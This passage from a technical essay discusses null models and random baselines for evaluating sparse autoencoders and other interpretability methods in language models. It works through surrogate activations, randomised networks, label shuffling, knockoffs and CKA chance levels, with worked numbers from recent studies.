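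Comparing SAEs with random baselines is also different from comparing them with competing methods. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language model output, SAEs did worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. That dispute is about whether SAEs are the best tool for a task. An SAE could steer poorly and still have found real features, or steer well with directions that match no single feature.

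In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) used a soft-frozen decoder in a different causal test, switching off one latent at a time and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Noël warns that the result of any single comparison between a trained dictionary and a baseline is one of a range of possible results, because it depends on choices that researchers seldom report.

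Adjusting for the size of an intervention can reverse the result. Noël compared a dictionary's rarest latents with similar latents from an untrained random dictionary and found that the rare latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones. Switching off the rare latents also changes the activations less. After Noël divided each effect by the size of this change, the rare latents had 1.69 times the effect of the random ones. Both differences were significant, so a researcher could have published either conclusion from the same data.

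The measured effect of a latent also depends on the token where it is tested. Researchers usually switch off a latent at the token where it is most active, but that token can differ between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs that differ only in their random seed share only about 30% of their features, so Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights. Even then, two SAEs had the same most active token for only 14% of latents in Gemma-2-2B. When each SAE was tested on its own tokens, differences between SAEs in how they ranked the latents accounted for 7.6% of the variance in measured effects. When all six were tested on the same tokens, that share was no longer distinguishable from zero. A trained SAE and its random baseline could therefore seem to differ partly because the researcher tested them on different tokens.

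## Which null models does an interpretability decomposition need?

Even random data can give a dictionary a high reconstruction score. Suppose that a model's activations are pure noise, with each of *n* coordinates an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. Take any *n* perpendicular axes and make a dictionary of 2*n* latents, one for each direction along each axis, so that no latent needs a negative activity. For every token, keep the 20% of coordinates furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. With many dimensions, this keeps the values beyond ±*t*, where *t* = 1.28, because a standard Gaussian variable falls outside that range 20% of the time. The share of variance explained is

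2 × ∫ *x*² *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *t* to ∞, = 2(*t* *f*(*t*) + 0.1) = 2(0.225 + 0.1) = 65%,

where *f* is the normal density and 0.1 is the probability of a value above *t*. Keeping the same 20% of coordinates for every token would explain only 20% of the variance. The rest comes from choosing the coordinates after seeing their values, as an SAE does.

| Coordinates kept | *t* | Variance explained |
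|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.58 | 8% |
| 5% | 1.96 | 28% |
| 10% | 1.64 | 44% |
| 20% | 1.28 | 65% |

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs that used about 160 latents to describe 2,304 activations, a ratio of 7%. At that ratio, pure noise gives 35% with a dictionary one sixteenth the size of theirs.

Unequal variances raise the score further. If a tenth of the axes have three times the standard deviation of the others, keeping the largest 20% of coordinates explains 77% of the variance. Real models can be far more uneven. In a vision model analysed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one principal component holds 96% of the variance. An SAE left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that component. In another setting, where the largest component held 4% of the variance, the unexplained share rose to 41% of the total, but only to 43% of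 the variance outside the largest component.

### A ladder of nulls

Several null models can account for such effects, and each tests a different claim.

| Null model | What it holds fixed | Claim it can test | Claim it can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian activations | Mean and covariance of the activations | The activations have structure beyond their covariance, such as sparse features | The model learned that structure |
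| Activations that keep token or position | Also the average activation of each token or position | Latents respond to context | Features of single tokens are real |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | The text, the architecture and the token vectors | The trained layers add structure | The SAE found the features that the model uses |
| Random dictionary | The trained model's activations, and the dictionary's size and sparsity | Learning the dictionary improves the score | Training the model created the structure |
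| Shuffled labels | The activations and the frequency of each label | A latent or probe is related to a concept at all | The model computes or uses the concept |

### Matching the covariance

An early test of sparsity shows why a null model's covariance matters. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, fitted dictionaries to token embeddings and estimated how many features were active at once. One of their two best measures divides the sum of a token's coefficients by the largest one, so three equal coefficients give 3. The other also penalises poor reconstruction. On that measure, the embeddings scored much lower than Gaussian noise, as expected if they are sparse. But the noise had the same variance in every direction. A Gaussian with nearly all its variance along one axis would need only one large coefficient and would score close to 1, despite having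 no sparse features.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, did match the covariance. They moved an early activation towards a target in 100 small steps and recorded the step at which the model's final activations changed fastest. They repeated this from 1,000 prompts for each of several kinds of target, including real activations from other prompts and draws from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real activations.

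Other targets were sums of SAE latents. In one set, the researchers replaced each active latent with another that is active about as often. In a more structured set, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest latent and the others. The last column below gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

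| Target | Average step of fastest change | KS distance from real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Gaussian with matched covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |
| Latents with matched frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Latents with matched frequency and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 |

GPT-2 therefore responds to something in real activations that their covariance doesn't contain, and latents at the right angles reproduce most of the effect. Part of the difference between the two synthetic sets arose because the less structured targets were further from the starting point, and the difference shrank when Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to the distance. A surrogate can match the data on one summary statistic but not another, and the structured targets failed a second test. Real activations can move some way before the final layer changes much, but this stable region was less pronounced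 around the synthetic ones.

Matching the covariance can also weaken a finding. Gurnee reported that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions far more than a random change of the same size did, which suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) repeated the comparison with random changes that reflected the covariance of real activations. These changes generally had an effect much closer to that of the SAE errors, and nearly the same effect at layer 6, although the results varied between layers.

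### Keeping the tokens

Gaussian surrogates lose the connection between activations and tokens. To keep it, an analyst could split each activation into the average for its token and a remainder, then replace only the remainder with Gaussian noise of the same covariance. A decomposition of these surrogates would still find a latent for the word "bank", but not one that responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers. The same procedure works for position in the text.

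A simpler version swaps whole activations between occurrences of the same token, so each activation is still real but no longer belongs to its context. The swap can test interpretability scores, because a description that predicts a latent's activity just as well afterward has captured only the token. This test would add a null distribution to the token entropy that Heap and colleagues measured. The swap can't test reconstruction, because it leaves the set of activations unchanged and an SAE would reconstruct it equally well.

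### Randomising the network

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research has similar problems. They propose applying each method to many randomised versions of a network and calculating a p-value from the results with the usual formula.

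They tried this on probes with 100 randomised networks each:

- Probes for the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, an older language model, did much better than guessing at every layer. None did significantly better than probes on randomised versions of BERT.
- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better only in BERT's middle layers.
- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places used Pythia-160M, and the randomised versions kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones.

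The places example shows why it can be important to keep the embeddings in the null model. Comparing the layers with guessing would credit them with geographical information that was already in the token vectors. Layers that don't exceed the null can still contain the information, however. Méloux and colleagues point out that much information about parts of speech is available in the embeddings and survives random layers.

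The type of randomisation also matters. Heap and colleagues found that randomised networks with the mean and variance of the trained weights resembled the trained network more closely than the network at initialisation did, and they suggest that the sizes of the weights are responsible. Matching those sizes gives a stricter null. Randomising a single block of layers can show whether that block is needed, and using partly trained networks can show when the structure appears.

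### Randomising the dictionary

Matching the covariance can make a random dictionary easier to beat. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests with a frozen encoder, evenly drawn weights explained 48% of the variance, while weights drawn with the activations' covariance explained only 11%. The editing score also fell, from 0.64 to 0.40. This is probably because the matched weights concentrate on the same few dominant directions, so many latents become near copies of one another. An analyst should try both and report the stronger baseline.

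A random dictionary should also have the same number of active latents as the real SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match items between collections such as knowledge graphs and libraries of formal mathematics, giving more weight to rare latents. Its control is a random encoder with 131,072 latents and a threshold that keeps about 123 of them active per token, as in the real SAE. The researchers decided in advance to keep their claim if the SAE was significantly ahead in at least 12 of 16 comparisons, and to attribute the result to sparse codes and the weighting of rare latents if the random dictionary was within noise of the SAE in at least 8.

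To test whether unequal variances were responsible, they also whitened the original activations, which gives every direction the same variance. Whitened activations matched or beat the SAE only on the two pairs of knowledge graphs. This control removes the covariance from the data, whereas a surrogate adds it to noise.

A narrower null keeps the subspace that the active latents span and rotates the axes within it. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses eight such rotations per prompt to study whether the effects of separate latents add up. If random axes in the same subspace give equally additive effects, the SAE's particular axes do not explain the additivity.

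Random dictionaries can also expose a faulty measure. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one on labelled images. Two measures that match latents to concepts were much lower for the untrained SAE, as they should be. A third measure was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones, so a high score on it can't be evidence of learning.

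### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the labels tests whether a latent's relationship with a concept could be due to chance. Chance matches are a serious concern because dictionaries contain so many latents. With 73,728 independent latents, the largest correlation by chance would be about 0.4 for 100 labelled texts and about 0.14 for 1,000. As with neural surrogates, the analyst has to repeat the whole search after every shuffle.

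An ordinary shuffle can remove too much structure to be a good null model for an interpretability decomposition, as it can for neural recordings. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) examines 22,528 latents from a model that predicts physical systems. The researchers correlated each latent's activity over time with a physical quantity in a simulation, and the highest correlation was 0.85. When they shuffled the quantity in time, the 99th percentile of the correlations was 0.30. About 10% of the latents exceeded this threshold with the unshuffled quantity, compared with the 1% expected by chance. But shuffling removes the quantity's smoothness, and two smooth series often correlate even when they are unrelated. Taking the quantity from an unrelated simulation would be a better control.

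Shuffling breaks the connection between the labels and every latent at once, so it can't show whether one latent adds anything to the others. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with a method called knockoffs. Each latent gets a Gaussian copy that has the same covariances with the other latents but contains no further information about the label. A classifier receives the latents and their copies, and *W* is the size of a latent's weight minus the size of its copy's. A latent that adds nothing should lose to its copy as often as it wins. The number of large negative values of *W* therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method selects latents above the smallest threshold *t* for which

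(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1.

For sentiment in Pythia-70M, 129 of the 512 most active latents beat their copies by enough to pass, so at most 11 can have lost by as much. Meeting the target of 10% false discoveries depends on the copies having the same joint distribution as the latents. SAE latents are often exactly zero and never negative, unlike Gaussian copies, so the true rate could differ. The other 75% of latents may still carry relevant signal, contrary to Enkhbayar's conclusion, because the test can miss weak signals and can fail to select either of two latents that carry the same information.

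### A tensor of prompts, positions and dimensions

Tensor maximum entropy (TME) could provide a more complete null for activations, but this is a proposal, and there seems to be no published example. If all the prompts have the same number of tokens, the activations form a tensor *X*(*d*, *p*, *l*), where *d* is the dimension, *p* the prompt and *l* the position in the text. Dimensions replace neurons, prompts replace conditions and positions replace times. With 2,304 dimensions, 1,000 prompts and 128 positions, the tensor has about 295 million entries. The three covariance tables contain about 3.2 million distinct numbers, about 1% as many, and TME would need at most 3,432 multipliers.

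The covariance across positions would reflect how smoothly the activations change along a text. Surrogates that preserve only this covariance could test a claim that the activations trace a meaningful curve in the first few principal components as the model processes the text. Stricter surrogates would also preserve the covariance across dimensions, and then across prompts, as those for neural data do for neurons and then conditions.

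The method would need some changes for language. Each position should play the same role in every prompt, as in "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", because the tenth words of two ordinary texts have little in common. The analyst should subtract each token's average activation first and add it back at the end, or the surrogates will no longer reflect which words were in the prompt. A component with nearly all the variance would need separate treatment because it would dominate every table.

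Computing time is another constraint, because each surrogate dataset needs a newly trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train an SAE on 500 million tokens. At that rate, twenty surrogates would take ten days and could give a p-value no lower than 1/21. At 512 tokens per prompt, the training text would contain nearly a million prompts, and their covariance table would have about half a trillion distinct numbers. Leaving out that table makes the surrogate prompts independent draws, so the analyst can generate as many as the SAE needs.

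### Similarity between models

Researchers also claim that different models represent texts in similar ways. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where *X* and *Y* contain the two models' centred activations, with one row per text. It is 1 if the representations are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. But unrelated representations don't score zero. For two sets of independent noise with *p* dimensions each and *n* texts, the expected value is about *p*/(*n* + *p*), which is 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 texts and 0.09 for 10,000 texts. Real activations have unequal variances, which lowers the chance level. Shuffling which text goes with which row of *Y* gives the right level, since it keeps both covariances.

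Even a CKA well above chance doesn't validate a particular mapping between models. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fitted a linear map from one Pythia model's activations to another's, then randomly rotated the map's output. The map's *R*² fell to about −0.96, close to the −1 expected when a prediction is unrelated to its target but has the same variance. CKA stayed the same because it is computed without the map. A criterion that accepted a map if either score exceeded 0.5 accepted 12 of 20 null evaluations. A further test altered one model's activations, used the map to transfer the change to the other model, and compared the effects on the outputs. It rejected all the null maps and accepted the genuine one in all four configurations.

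### Where the analogy with neuroscience weakens

That last test would be very hard to perform on two brains. In a language model, researchers can record every unit, change any activation, and run as much text as they like. They can also randomise the model's weights and record from it again, which they can't do with the connections in a monkey's cortex.

With so much data, tests rarely lack power, and even tiny differences become significant. Suppose an SAE explains 85.0% of the variance in real activations and 84.9% in surrogates, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between tokens. With a million independent tokens of each kind, the difference is seven standard errors. The structured targets in GPT-2 were the closest match to real activations, yet with 1,000 targets of each kind, their KS distance of 0.11 has a p-value of about 0.00001. Trained layers predicted the locations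 of places only slightly better than random layers did, but by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Reporting the size of the excess therefore matters even more here than in neuroscience.

More text doesn't increase the number of trained networks or SAEs, however. The sentiment test compared one trained BERT with 100 randomised ones. Additional reviews would measure each network's accuracy more precisely, but the random networks would still differ from one another. When the variation comes from training, power can remain low even with more text.

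Interventions can also test whether a feature does what its description implies. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* associates each latent with the next token that becomes unusually common when the latent is active. This criterion rejected all 16 null latents. Removing a latent's contribution made the model specifically worse at predicting the associated token for 45% of the 405 strongly associated latents, compared with 0.5% of equally active control latents. The association is therefore informative, but a latent can pass a criterion that rejects every null latent and still lack the expected effect.

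Interventions need controls matched for size, as Noël's comparison of rare and random latents showed. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) studies a model of electrical recordings from the scalp. Filtering out the alpha rhythm, a prominent brain wave, had 7.3 times the effect of a sham filter on how often the SAE's latents were active. The ratio fell to 1.4 when both filters distorted the signal equally. Dividing the original effects by the spectral energy removed gave a ratio of 0.28, so the sham filter had the larger effect per unit of energy.

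Reconstruction errors can also distort the comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes an edit that leaves them in place:

*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*),

where *h* is the original activation, *D* the decoder, and *z* and *z*′ the latents before and after the edit. If the latents don't change, neither does the activation, so the effect of an edit can't come from poor reconstruction.

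An intervention that has no effect can be misleading too. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network with two internal units, *A* and *B*, that both copy an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 changes nothing, because the other still copies *X*, so removing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters. Setting *A* to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which reveals the pathway that the removals missed.
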